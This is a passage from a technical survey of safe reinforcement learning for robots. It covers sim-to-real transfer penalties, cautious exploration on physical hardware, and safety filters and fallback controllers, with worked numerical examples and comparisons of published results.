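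The cost can also penalise the right action. With λ = 20, each step of hard braking adds about 0.5 to the cost. An emergency stop takes five steps on the driest floor, so it adds about 2.5. If a collision adds only 1 and ends the run, hitting a person who steps out has a lower cost than braking for them. The designer has to make a collision cost far more than the braking that prevents it.

In three simulated walking tasks, eight predictions per step were enough to keep the policies within budget, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer than training with none. The method also worked for a camera-guided policy that balanced a pole on a simulated cart. The program calculated v from the full state, which the policy never received.

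### What the theorem requires

The argument for SPiDR starts from a limit on how far the physical cost can exceed the simulated one:

physical cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and physical next states, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. L is the maximum change in expected future cost per unit change in the state. If a shift of one metre changes the expected number of collisions by at most 1, γ is 0.99 and the simulator is wrong by a millimetre per step, the last term is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1 collisions. The earlier bound based on total variation could treat the same millimetre as a complete mismatch. However, L can be large beside an obstacle, where a few centimetres can determine whether the robot crashes. If L is 10 collisions per metre, the same error allows about 1 extra collision.

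As and colleagues prove that if the penalty at every state and action is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest W for any of the simulators, a policy that meets the budget with the penalty also meets it on the robot. Nobody can compute W without data from the robot, so SPiDR uses λv in its place. A second theorem justifies this with high probability for a large enough λ, under these assumptions:

- The expected future cost changes smoothly with the state, so L is finite.
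- The robot behaves much like the average of the simulators. The measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the robot can do something that the simulators give zero probability.
- Each simulator is also close to that average.
- The simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount, so v is never close to zero.
- Every part of the state stays within fixed limits.

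The argument also assumes that some policy can meet the budget with the penalty included, and that costs follow the same rule in simulation and on the robot. The constants in the second theorem grow with the number of possible states, so the theorem gives no usable value of λ for a robot with continuous position and speed. Tangri and Calliess add that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular trained policy in its actual surroundings.

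If λ is too small, SPiDR can accept an unsafe policy, just as plain averaging can. Suppose a slower policy has a cost of 1 on dry floors and 6 on wet ones, for an average of 3.5. If the disagreement penalty adds 1, the total of 4.5 is within the limit of 5, even though the robot still exceeds that limit on a wet floor.

### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots without training on either. The race car, steered using positions from a motion-capture system, had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. Each contact with an obstacle counted toward the safety budget by an amount equal to the car's kinetic energy, so harder crashes counted for more. Over five trials per policy, SPiDR stayed within budget on average. The policy trained with domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on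 the physical car. It also earned less reward because it often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's more cautious policy drove slowly enough to stop there.

In a simulated version of the task, As and colleagues widened the randomization range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit in the test simulator.

The second robot was a Unitree Go1, which has four legs and had to follow commands for speed and turning. Its cost counted the steps on which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, so these trials concern wear and self-collision rather than navigation. Over ten trials per policy, SPiDR met the cost budget on the robot, while domain randomization met it only in simulation. The result was the same when the team replaced soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to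 the robot, so SPiDR's extra caution did little harm to walking.

RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This is a weak comparison of the two ideas because As and colleagues trained RAMU with its default settings in a single simulator, as its designers intended, whereas SPiDR also had domain randomization. They suggest that the lack of randomization explains the falls and that a combination might transfer better. In simulation, the two methods did about equally well on four balancing and walking tasks.

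### Choosing λ on the robot

With SPiDR, users choose λ instead of estimating how wrong the simulator is. As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v in simulation and choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then run the policy with the largest λ on the physical robot and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the race car, they tried λ values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 kept the cost within budget while the car still reached the goal.

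So the zero-shot claim applies only to the first policy run on the robot, and only if the designer chose a large enough λ. Later choices of λ use data from the physical robot. The right λ also depends on units, because v adds up variances of different quantities. Giving positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies their variances by 10,000, which changes what the policy avoids. If λ is too large, the robot may have no permitted route.

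A harder problem arises when all the simulators make the same error. If none of them includes the litter boat's thruster limit, they all make the same prediction when the boat reverses thrust, so the penalty is zero where the simulators are least accurate. Changing λ can't correct this because λ only multiplies the penalty. The theorem assumes that such cases don't occur.

One experiment suggests that SPiDR can still help when the simulators share an error. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a model that left out the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the safety constraint. The penalty probably made the car drive more slowly, and a slower car slides less. Slower driving wouldn't reduce some other shared errors, such as a glass door missing from every range reading.

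SPiDR also limits only the average cost, so a robot that usually drives perfectly but occasionally gets wedged against a shelf could still satisfy the constraint. A designer could train a WCSAC-style critic on the penalised costs, but SPiDR's theorem covers only averages, so a guarantee on CVaR would need a new proof. As and colleagues tested a partial remedy on a simulated pole-balancing task by using Sauté RL, which limits the cost of each run, as the solver. The resulting policy exceeded the budget in the changed test environment without the disagreement penalty and met it with a large enough one.

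### A guide trained under disturbances

Disturbing the robot's actions is another way to prepare it for unknown physics, since a push on the wheels can imitate a slippery floor. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) uses such disturbances to train a *guide*, a safe policy that later supervises a *student* while it learns a task in a new environment. The paper builds on *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), whose safety guarantee required the new environment to have the same safety-related dynamics as the old one.

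The guide learns without a task reward, so it gets a bonus for moving around. Otherwise, standing still would be the easiest way to stay within its cost limit. Three disturbances were compared: a bonus for varied actions, random noise mixed into the actions, and an adversary that mixes in actions chosen to raise the cost. Guides trained under disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some supervised their students without any violation in difficult environments where guides trained without them failed.

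The accompanying theorem guarantees safety if the guide stays within budget for all dynamics within a distance δ of the training environment. Its practical help is limited because δ has to be large enough to include every possible target environment, and nobody knows that distance beforehand. Zubia and colleagues note that a link between δ and the size of the disturbance exists only for special cases. If δ is very large, there may be no safe policy.

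The student controls the robot until the first cost in an episode, and the guide takes over from then on. The guide can still steer the robot away before it touches anything if that cost comes from entering a marked zone around a cabinet, but if the cost comes from driving off a staircase, the guide takes over too late to prevent the fall.

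## Learning on the physical robot without damaging it

SPiDR's disagreement penalty can keep a robot out of places that are safe in the real building but where the simulators disagree. If they disagree widely enough, no policy meets the budget. As and colleagues see two remedies for that case, a better simulator or safe learning on the robot itself. Improving the simulator requires knowing what is wrong with it. Learning on the robot can correct for errors nobody has identified. If a boat keeps training on the water, its data will include any thruster lag, even if nobody suspected it, and a wheeled robot can adjust as its tyres wear.

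But ordinary training would wreck most robots. At the office robot's pace, Wang and colleagues' simulated robot would have collided about every 32 seconds during training.

### The gap that caution never tests

Suppose five critics estimate the return from the narrow gap, where a safe passage returns 10 and a crash returns −20. Four predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts 10 or −20 with equal probability. Pooling the five predictions gives a crash probability of 0.1. The gap then has an average return of 7 and a CVaR of −2 at α = 0.25, the same as when the crashes were due to chance, while the detour still returns 6.

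If the gap is safe, a risk-neutral robot will drive through it a few times and correct the fifth critic's error. A robot with α = 0.25 always takes the detour, so it collects no data from the gap, never corrects the error and loses 4 points on every trip.

Many exploration methods do the opposite and reward a robot for going where its predictions disagree. Such a robot would soon learn that the gap is safe, but it would also drive toward the top of a staircase if its critics disagreed about doing so. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that safety constraints can restrict exploration too much, especially when the robot must estimate them from data. It illustrates a milder rule that scales down only actions that head toward a constraint.

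### RACER

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) taught a model car to drive fast off-road without training in simulation. Their program starts the car at low speeds and raises its speed limit as the critics' estimates become more certain.

RACER's critics predict probabilities for fixed return bins, as C51 does. RACER averages these probabilities across the ensemble and takes the CVaR of the pooled distribution, which is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs. For the five critics at the gap, the separate CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 10 for four of them and −20 for the fifth. Their average is 4, but the pooled CVaR is −20. One pessimistic critic can therefore be enough to stop the car. In a simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine analyse, only one critic had predicted the failure. The mean of the pooled distribution stayed fairly high, but its CVaR dropped sharply.

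The critics' predictions can also match by chance for a speed that the car has never tried. During training, the program therefore narrows the spread of predictions for actions within the current limits and widens it for actions beyond them, which gives untried speeds a low CVaR.

The actor learns to raise the pooled CVaR of the remaining return, the same greedy rule that DSAC uses. A further step then forces the actor's proposed speed a into the current limits:

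output = μ + h tanh((a − μ)/h)

where μ is the midpoint between the limits and h is half the distance between them. If the limits are 0 and 1 metre per second and the actor proposes 2, the output is 0.998. Raising the upper limit to 1.2 changes this output to 1.19 but leaves a proposal of 0.5 at about 0.50. The car's behaviour at familiar speeds therefore hardly changes when the limit moves.

After each update, the program moves the limit in the direction that raises the pooled CVaR. The limit rises if the critics predict that driving slightly faster would improve the worst tenth of outcomes. It stays the same or falls if their predictions for speeds near the limit are uncertain.

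This partly addresses the gap. The car can try a bend at 1 metre per second, where a crash has a ninth of the energy it would have at 3 metres per second, and use what it learns to judge the risk at 1.2 metres per second. The approach works for speed because danger usually increases gradually with speed. A robot can't test a staircase as gently, because it still falls if it rolls slowly over the edge.

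### RACER's crashes on the track and in simulation

The physical car was one-tenth scale and drove a figure-eight course outdoors. It measured its own motion and used satellite positioning to get the direction of the next two checkpoints. It had no camera or range readings, so the experiment tested fast driving on one course, not how well the car avoided unfamiliar obstacles.

RACER's car failed twice in about 1,200 seconds of training, both times at or below 2 metres per second. By the end it lapped the course in 5.2 seconds, at 3.32 metres per second. Stachowicz and Levine compared it with FastRLAP, a system based on soft actor-critic that learns only average returns. FastRLAP's car failed four times, two of them above 2 metres per second, and was lapping in 5.9 seconds by the end, at 2.92 metres per second. If both methods had the same failure rate, six failures would split at least this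 much in RACER's favour about a third of the time, so the hardware result is encouraging but weak.

The evidence from simulation is much stronger. Stachowicz and Levine trained each method five times for 250,000 steps on flat and bumpy ground and counted rollovers during training:

| Training | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
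| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| The same with a constraint on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without changing limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

The constraint used a Lagrange multiplier and prevented few rollovers. A multiplier rises only after failures, which is too late for a robot that must be safe while it learns. The car trained with RACER avoided most of the rollovers and ended up faster than the one trained with soft actor-critic. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare crashes distort an ordinary critic's estimates, so a car that crashes less often learns better.

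Too much caution did slow the simulated car. Its speed fell sharply when α was 0.05 or lower, while α = 0.1 gave a higher speed and far fewer failures than risk-neutral training. (The paper counts α from the other end, so its 0.9 means the worst tenth.)

RACER depends on a range of actions that is safe from the start. Driving slowly is safe for a small car, but limiting a drone to low thrust would make it fall. Even with a safe starting range, 69 rollovers would be far too many for a full-sized vehicle, and Stachowicz and Levine don't claim to guarantee safety. The critics also need examples of failure to learn from, and a car without earlier data gets those by crashing.

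### ActSafe: exploring only with policies judged safe

A robot can sometimes learn about the gap without entering it. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use a learned model of how the robot moves, which predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ for each prediction. Every model that stays within these uncertainty ranges counts as plausible. The program accepts a policy π only if its expected cost is within the budget d even under the worst plausible model f:

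max over f of C(π, f) ≤ d

Among the accepted policies, the program runs the one with the largest total σ, because its data should be the most informative. The new data reduce σ and rule out some of the models, so more policies pass the test. After a set number of episodes, the program stops selecting for uncertainty and maximises reward under the same constraint.

Suppose the gap leaves 6 centimetres on each side of the robot, and the model can predict the robot's position after a turn only to within 10 centimetres. Under the worst plausible model the robot hits the frame, so the program rejects the gap. The robot can still practise the same turn on open floor. Once the uncertainty has fallen to 4 centimetres, the robot clears the frame under every plausible model and the program accepts the gap.

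This works because the robot steers the same way on open floor as in the gap. If the uncertainty is about the gap itself, such as whether somebody has waxed the floor there, practice elsewhere may not reduce it and the robot may never enter. This is consistent with ActSafe's theory, which guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those the program can reach by enlarging the safe set step by step.

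### What ActSafe assumes

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget. The main assumptions are:

- The designer knows at least one policy that is safe on the robot, perhaps from simulation or recorded demonstrations.
- The robot's motion changes smoothly with its state and action, within known bounds.
- Random disturbances follow the same bell curve everywhere.
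- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty.

The first assumption may fail because of the sim-to-real gap. A starting policy from simulation may be unsafe on the robot, in which case the first episode can exceed the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers deployment on humanoid and aerial robots, gives a weaker guarantee for this case. The paper's bound on safety violations holds throughout training if the initial policy is safe. Otherwise, violations decay to that bound, and the robot can still break before they reach it.

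The robot's dynamics are not smooth at contact. A wheel stops abruptly when it touches a kerb, so data from a metre away are little help in predicting what happens there. If the model is also overconfident, the true dynamics fall outside the plausible set, and the program can accept a policy that crashes.

The theoretical guarantee also requires a lot of data. The number of exploration episodes that guarantees a nearly optimal policy grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

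### ActSafe's results in simulation

All of ActSafe's experiments used simulated robots. On two small tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a pole on a cart, ActSafe learned for ten episodes using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are. It received no penalties for unsafe behavior during learning, while a version that ignored the uncertainty did, but it ended with a lower reward than that version.

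For camera-guided navigation, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They added λσ to the cost, much as SPiDR does with its simulators, instead of searching for the worst model, and they chose λ by hand. Their policies exceeded the budget much less than those of the other methods. But each training run began with 200,000 steps in which the program did not enforce safety, and those steps would take more than eight hours of driving at the office robot's pace.

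Training in a simulator can replace this dangerous period. In another test, the program trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator, then continued in a second that stood in for the physical robot and had different motor gearing and floor damping. The switch was not always safe without the allowance for uncertainty and the solver that keeps each update within the constraint. The allowance sometimes lowered the reward.

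The safety limits could also speed up exploration. On a task where the cart had to swing up its pole, ActSafe needed a million steps of exploration, while an unconstrained program needed 1.25 million. The unconstrained program had more situations to explore, many of them useless for the task.

### Switching to a cautious policy during a run

ActSafe accepts or rejects a policy before the run. SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, checks every action and switches to a cautious policy when the budget is at risk. The cautious policy can come from simulation or from recorded data. At step t, the exploring policy keeps control as long as

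cost so far + γᵗQ < d

where Q is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy.

Suppose the budget is 0.2 and the robot has used 0.05 of it early in a run. As the robot approaches the gap, Q is 0.1, so the exploring policy continues. At the entrance, Q rises to 0.3 and the cautious policy takes over. By then the robot has got closer to the gap than the cautious policy alone would have taken it, and has collected data on the way.

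The program trains the exploring policy inside its learned model, where each run ends when the cautious policy would take over. The exploring policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have collected from that point. It therefore gains from avoiding a takeover only if it can do better than the cautious policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode if the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model and the model's uncertainty is accurate. However, the budget limits discounted cost, so later collisions count less. With γ = 0.99 and a collision cost of 1 that ends the run, a certain collision after 161 steps (24 seconds for the office robot) adds less than 0.2 to the total. The budget would allow this crash, although the penalty for uncertainty in Q may still make the cautious policy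 take over. A navigation robot would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

On simulated tasks, SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. Wendl and colleagues also report that it learned safely on physical hardware, which ActSafe's experiments did not include.

### SafeAPT: choosing among prepared policies

Learning on the physical robot is safer if less remains to be learned there. In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) prepare a large set of policies in simulation and use physical trials only to choose among them. They tested the method on a robot arm that hits an ice hockey puck toward a target. The puck had to stop at least 10 centimetres from the table's edge.

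The program first divides the table into cells. For each cell, it searches for the safest policy that sends the puck there. It tests every candidate under several friction values and records the puck's smallest distance from the edge across those tests as the candidate's safety score.

On the physical arm, two Gaussian processes predict the reward and the safety score of each prepared policy. They start from the simulated values and correct them after every shot. For the next trial, the program considers only policies that satisfy

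m − κs ≥ required safety score

where m is the predicted safety score, s its uncertainty and κ a caution setting. It then tries the one with the largest expected improvement in reward. Each trial also changes the predictions for nearby cells, so a shot that stops 15 centimetres from the edge gives information about shots aimed closer to it.

If the predictions are accurate, κ = 2 limits the chance of a violation to 2.3 percent per trial. Over 15 independent trials, the chance of at least one violation could reach 29 percent. With κ = 3, the chance over 15 trials would be at most 2 percent, but the program would reject more good policies.

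Kaushik and colleagues repeated the physical experiment eight times, with up to 15 shots each. The highest possible reward was 1:

| Method | Best reward before a violation | Violations per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 | 0 |
| Without updating the safety scores | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| Policies prepared with one friction value | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| Search without prepared policies | 0.43 | 0.72 |

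The version that didn't update its safety scores often broke the limit on the physical arm, even though its policies had been safe across the whole simulated range. Safety scores from simulation were therefore unreliable even after randomization, but a few physical shots were enough to correct them. SafeAPT had no violations on the arm, but it averaged between 0 and 0.33 violations per 20 trials in three simulated tasks, so it can still fail.

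SafeAPT assumes that the true friction lies within the simulated range of 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.2, a puck would slide twice as far as at 0.4, and the first shot could leave the table before the program had any data to correct itself with. The method also benefits from a safety score that measures how near each trial came to a violation. A navigation team could use the smallest distance to an obstacle in the same way, whereas a count of collisions would give no warning before the first one. The arm started every shot from the same position, which a robot moving through a building can't do.

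*SLAC* (2025) uses simulation to train a network that learns combinations of movements instead of a complete policy. The reward penalises large or abrupt commands, collisions and excessive force. The physical robot then learns its task using these combinations, so even random exploration should be gentler than random motor commands. This protection still depends on the simulator modelling contacts and forces roughly correctly.

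### Fine-tuning a policy on the robot

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished policy, and it can make that policy worse before making it better. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) traces this to the critic, which is inaccurate on the robot at first because it learned from simulated data. If the actor follows the critic's estimates immediately, the policy can lose skills that already worked. The paper's remedy is to keep or collect earlier experience before training starts, update the actor later and more slowly than the critic, and restore the training program's internal state. The paper applies this method to physical robots in manipulation, walking and navigation. It makes fine-tuning more reliable but does not set a limit on collisions.

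Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, limit how much the policy can change. They freeze the weights W from simulation and add a small correction to each layer, so that an input x produces

Wx + BAx

where B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs, this leaves 384 numbers to train instead of 32,768. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the policy it learned in simulation. A separate recovery policy returns the robot to a stable stance if it tilts too far.

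Daneshmand and colleagues tested their method on a four-legged Unitree Go2 that had to trot and jump, with a motion-capture system measuring its position and speed. They report that 60 minutes of training on the physical robot improved performance more with their method than with fine-tuning of all the weights.

They also counted falls and other failures during fine-tuning, averaged over four trainings. For trotting, training all the weights caused 14.25 failures without the recovery policy and 7.5 with it, and SLowRL had none. For jumping, the averages were 69, 17.5 and 2, in the same order. These counts are weak evidence about physical robots because it is unclear whether the failures happened on the robot or in a simulator. The paper's text also differs from its table. It reports 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping, and none for SLowRL on either task.

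Daneshmand and colleagues warn that a safety critic trained in simulation can be wrong on the robot for the same reasons as the policy it protects. They trained their own recovery policy in simulation too, with randomized mass, friction and pushes. If the physical floor is more slippery than any simulated floor, the robot may fall while trying to recover.

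## Safety filters and fallback controllers around the learned policy

A recovery policy like the one Daneshmand and colleagues used can stay on the robot after training ends. The learned policy then proposes each action, and separate software checks it and replaces it if it looks dangerous. This software is a *safety filter*, or shield. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into three parts:

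- A *fallback policy* can keep the robot safe from certain states, for instance by braking to a stop.
- A *monitor* receives the robot's state and the proposed action, and judges whether the action is safe.
- An *intervention scheme* outputs the proposed action if it passes and a safer one if it doesn't.

The monitor should pass an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe in every state the action might lead to. If the fallback can also keep the robot safe from its starting state, the robot stays safe however bad the learned policy is, because a working fallback is always available. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, call the conditions for this guarantee the filter's *operational design domain*. These conditions include an accurate model of the robot's motion, a limit on disturbances and a map of free space.

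### Stopping distance

The simplest monitor for a wheeled robot compares the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path with the distance it needs to stop:

stopping distance = v × delay + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed and a the braking deceleration. At 0.6 metres per second, with a delay of 0.15 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21 metres. If a wet floor allows only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 metres.

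A filter set for the dry floor still brakes only when the obstacle is 0.21 metres away. On the wet floor, the robot therefore hits the obstacle at 0.49 metres per second, about four fifths of its original speed. So the filter also has a sim-to-real gap, even though it contains no learned network. An engineer could set a to 0.5 everywhere, but the robot would then keep 0.45 metres from obstacles on dry floors too.

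### Barrier functions and reachability

A stopping check does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. A *control barrier function* h makes the intervention more gradual. It measures the robot's safety margin, and is zero or more in every safe state. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − k) h(now)

so the robot can use up at most a fraction k of its margin in one step. Let h be the room left over if the robot braked now. At a steady 0.6 metres per second, h shrinks by 9 centimetres every 0.15 seconds. With k = 0.1, the filter starts slowing the robot when h falls below 90 centimetres, and with k = 0.5, when it falls below 18. *Physical AI* adds that such a filter needs up-to-date state estimates and a fallback for when the program finds no action that satisfies the condition.

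*Reachability* analysis also considers steering. It gives each state a value, which is the smallest clearance the robot would have during the rest of the run if it acted as safely as possible. A robot may be 40 centimetres from a table but moving so fast that even its best turn would bring it within 2 centimetres. The value of that state is 2 centimetres, and the filter intervenes if this is below its threshold.

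A program can calculate such values exactly only for problems with few variables. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does a related calculation before training starts, finding the lowest achievable probability of entering lava in small grid worlds. For a camera-guided robot, researchers train a network to approximate the values, so the monitor can also have learning errors.

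### A filter with the wrong friction

Borquez and Fisac measured the effect of errors in a filter's model. They trained a simulated race car on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then tested it on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. A barrier-function filter calculated the car's clearance under three fallback manoeuvres: braking straight ahead, at full left lock and at full right lock. The filter's model used a friction coefficient of 1.05. They then lowered the simulator's friction to 0.6 without changing the filter.

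They compared fixed values of k with a version that set k from the policy's confidence. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, supplied the confidence score. It reconstructs familiar observations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error lowered the confidence and made the filter stricter. These are the results of 60 laps per method:

| Filter | Crashes, friction 1.05 | Lap time (s) | Crashes, friction 0.6 | Lap time (s) |
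|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | – |
| Strict, k = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Permissive, k = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| k set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

Every filter prevented all crashes when the friction value was correct. When it was wrong, the permissive filter let the car crash on a sixth of its laps, while the strict one left enough margin to compensate for the error.

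The confidence score can't detect friction. It helped because the sharp corners, where the low grip mattered most, were also unfamiliar. On a slippery corner that looked like the training tracks, confidence would have stayed high and the filter would have stayed permissive. The fixed strict filter was just as safe and only half a second slower per lap, so a cautious designer could reasonably have chosen it instead.

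### Two policies and an intermediate stage

Hsu, Ren and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, trained a filter together with the policy it guards. A *performance policy* drives to a target, and a *backup policy* keeps away from obstacles. Both use ordinary camera images without depth. The backup policy's critic learns reachability values through

V(s,a) = (1 − γ)c(s) + γ min{c(s), max V(s′,a′)}

where c(s) is the present clearance and the maximum is over the next action. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) As γ rises toward 1 during training, V approaches the smallest clearance on the rest of the run under the safest driving. If V for the performance policy's action falls below a threshold, the backup policy's action replaces it.

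This critic can learn from near misses, because passing a chair at 3 centimetres gives a lower value than passing it at 30. Two earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, predict the probability of a collision and learn only from whether one happened. In five simulated settings, Hsu and colleagues report 4 to 77 percent fewer safety violations than with earlier safe-learning methods during later training, and 26 to 54 percent fewer in tests afterwards.

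Training has two stages. In the first, "Sim", the robot practises in 500 synthetic rooms with randomly arranged furniture. At first the backup policy often drives, and the filter rarely intervenes because its critic is still unreliable. The program gradually gives the performance policy more control and turns the filter on. In the second stage, "Lab", the filter is always on and the robot trains in conditions closer to its future workplace. This stage could take place at a physical test site, but Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms with realistic layouts.

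At the start of each run, the performance policy also receives a list of random numbers, and different lists lead to different routes around the same furniture. Lab training freezes both networks and changes only the distribution of these lists, so that the robot more often takes the kinds of route that work.

### What the guarantee covers

The Lab stage also produces a guarantee, using a method called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of Lab rooms,

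success in new rooms ≥ success in Lab rooms − √[(K + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)]

Both success rates are averages over rooms and random lists. N is the number of Lab rooms, and K, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Lab training moved the distribution of the lists. A large K increases the subtraction because the training may have fitted those particular rooms too closely. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 0.01. Even with K = 0, the formula then subtracts 7 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19 for 100, which is why the method needs hundreds of rooms. (They calculated their published figures with a slightly tighter version.)

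The guarantee covers the average over new rooms from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so a robot can meet it and still collide every time in one kitchen. It applies to the physical building only if the building, its camera images and the robot's motion could have come from this distribution. Hsu and colleagues measured the robot's dynamics and used realistic furniture to make this plausible. But the theorem assumes a good match and does not measure the sim-to-real gap between their simulated Lab and the building.

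### Thirty runs in a university building

The physical robot was a four-legged Ghost Spirit with a camera on its front. Each policy had three runs at each of ten indoor locations. The counts follow from the published rates:

| Policy | Guaranteed success (%) | Simulated success (%) | Physical successes in 30 | Physical collisions in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backup policy | 70.1 | 78.6 | 23 | 4 |
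| Without backup policy | 29.7 | 36.6 | 13 | 17 |
| SQRL | – | 71.2 | 20 | 10 |

The policy with the filter did much better than the same kind of policy without one. Its advantage over SQRL, 4 collisions against 10, could be due to chance because there were so few runs. Hsu and colleagues point out that the physical success rate of 77 percent is above the guaranteed 70.1 percent, but the guarantee is for an average over all rooms, and thirty runs in ten chosen places are a weak test of it. Although this is one of the few physical tests of a learned navigation policy with a learned fallback, a robot that collides on 4 of 30 short trips is not ready to work unsupervised.

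Some failures in the realistic simulated rooms were attributed to the backup policy, which had trouble controlling a robot of this size in tight spaces.

### A simplified model with a tracking controller

A safety filter for a drone can require a model of the drone's full motion, including rotation. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) avoids this by training the policy on a simplified drone and relying on a lower-level controller to make the full drone behave like the simplified one.

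In a *cascade system*, one group of variables affects another but not the other way round. A drone's tilt determines how it accelerates sideways, but its position doesn't affect how it tilts. In the simplified model, the drone takes on any requested tilt instantly. The policy learns which tilts to request, with a probability of at most δ of leaving a safe region during the run. On the full drone, the lower-level controller rotates the body toward the requested tilt, with some lag. The probability of staying safe for the whole run is then at least

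1 − δ − L(e₀ + bD)/(1 − r)

where

- e₀ is the expected gap between the requested and actual tilt at the start;
- r is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step, and b is the gap added per degree of change in the request (the paper writes α and β);
- D is a limit on the total expected change in the requested tilt over the run;
- L converts a gap in tilt into a difference in next-step probabilities, measured by total variation.

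A one-degree gap that shrinks by the factor r at each step adds up to at most 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) degrees over the run. All the gaps together therefore add up to at most (e₀ + bD)/(1 − r). They can change the probability of any event, including leaving the safe region, by at most L(e₀ + bD)/(1 − r).

With δ = 0.025, L = 0.01 per degree, e₀ = 0, b = 0.5 and D = 20 degrees, for example, a controller with r = 0.5 gives a guarantee of at least 77.5 percent, while a slower one with r = 0.8 gives only 47.5 percent. If a jerky policy changes its requests by a total of 100 degrees instead of 20, the guarantee is useless even with the faster controller. Any policy could reach that total on a long enough run.

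Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. The safe region ended at the target's horizontal position, so any overshoot counted as a violation. They varied how fast the controller responded (2 to 12 radians per second) and how strongly it damped swings (0.2 to 1.0), and ran each setting from 100 starting positions. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (5 radians per second or below) and weakly damped (0.6 or below).

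This supports the general claim that better tracking preserves safety, but it doesn't test the formula, because they report no value of the bound for this drone. Their drone equations contain no noise, so the total variation is 1 for any gap in tilt, however small, and no finite L fits. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exact whenever the tilt is correct. It could cover a lag like that of the litter boat's thrusters if a controller tracked the requested thrust, but it doesn't cover unmodelled wind or an obstacle missing from the observation. The tracking controller also doesn't work as a safety filter, because it tracks dangerous requests as closely as safe ones.

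### A policy that learns with its filter

A filter also changes how the robot responds to the policy's actions. NAVER LABS Europe's *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI* describes a robot with a "software bumper" that slows or stops it near obstacles. When training didn't simulate the bumper correctly, the robot still reached its goals but needed several attempts in complicated places because the bumper kept overriding its policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

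Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, applied this idea to a distributional policy. Their simulated car had to cross or join traffic at intersections where parked vehicles blocked its view. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy increased, reduced or maintained the car's acceleration.

The filter simulates the chosen action until the next decision under worst-case assumptions:

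- A hidden vehicle is coming at top speed from the nearest point that the car can't see.
- Every visible vehicle's position and speed are wrong by three standard deviations.
- Crossing traffic accelerates, and the vehicle in front brakes hard.

The filter allows the action if, after taking it, the car could still stop half a metre before the conflict zone or leave the intersection with half a second to spare. Otherwise, the filter performs an emergency manoeuvre.

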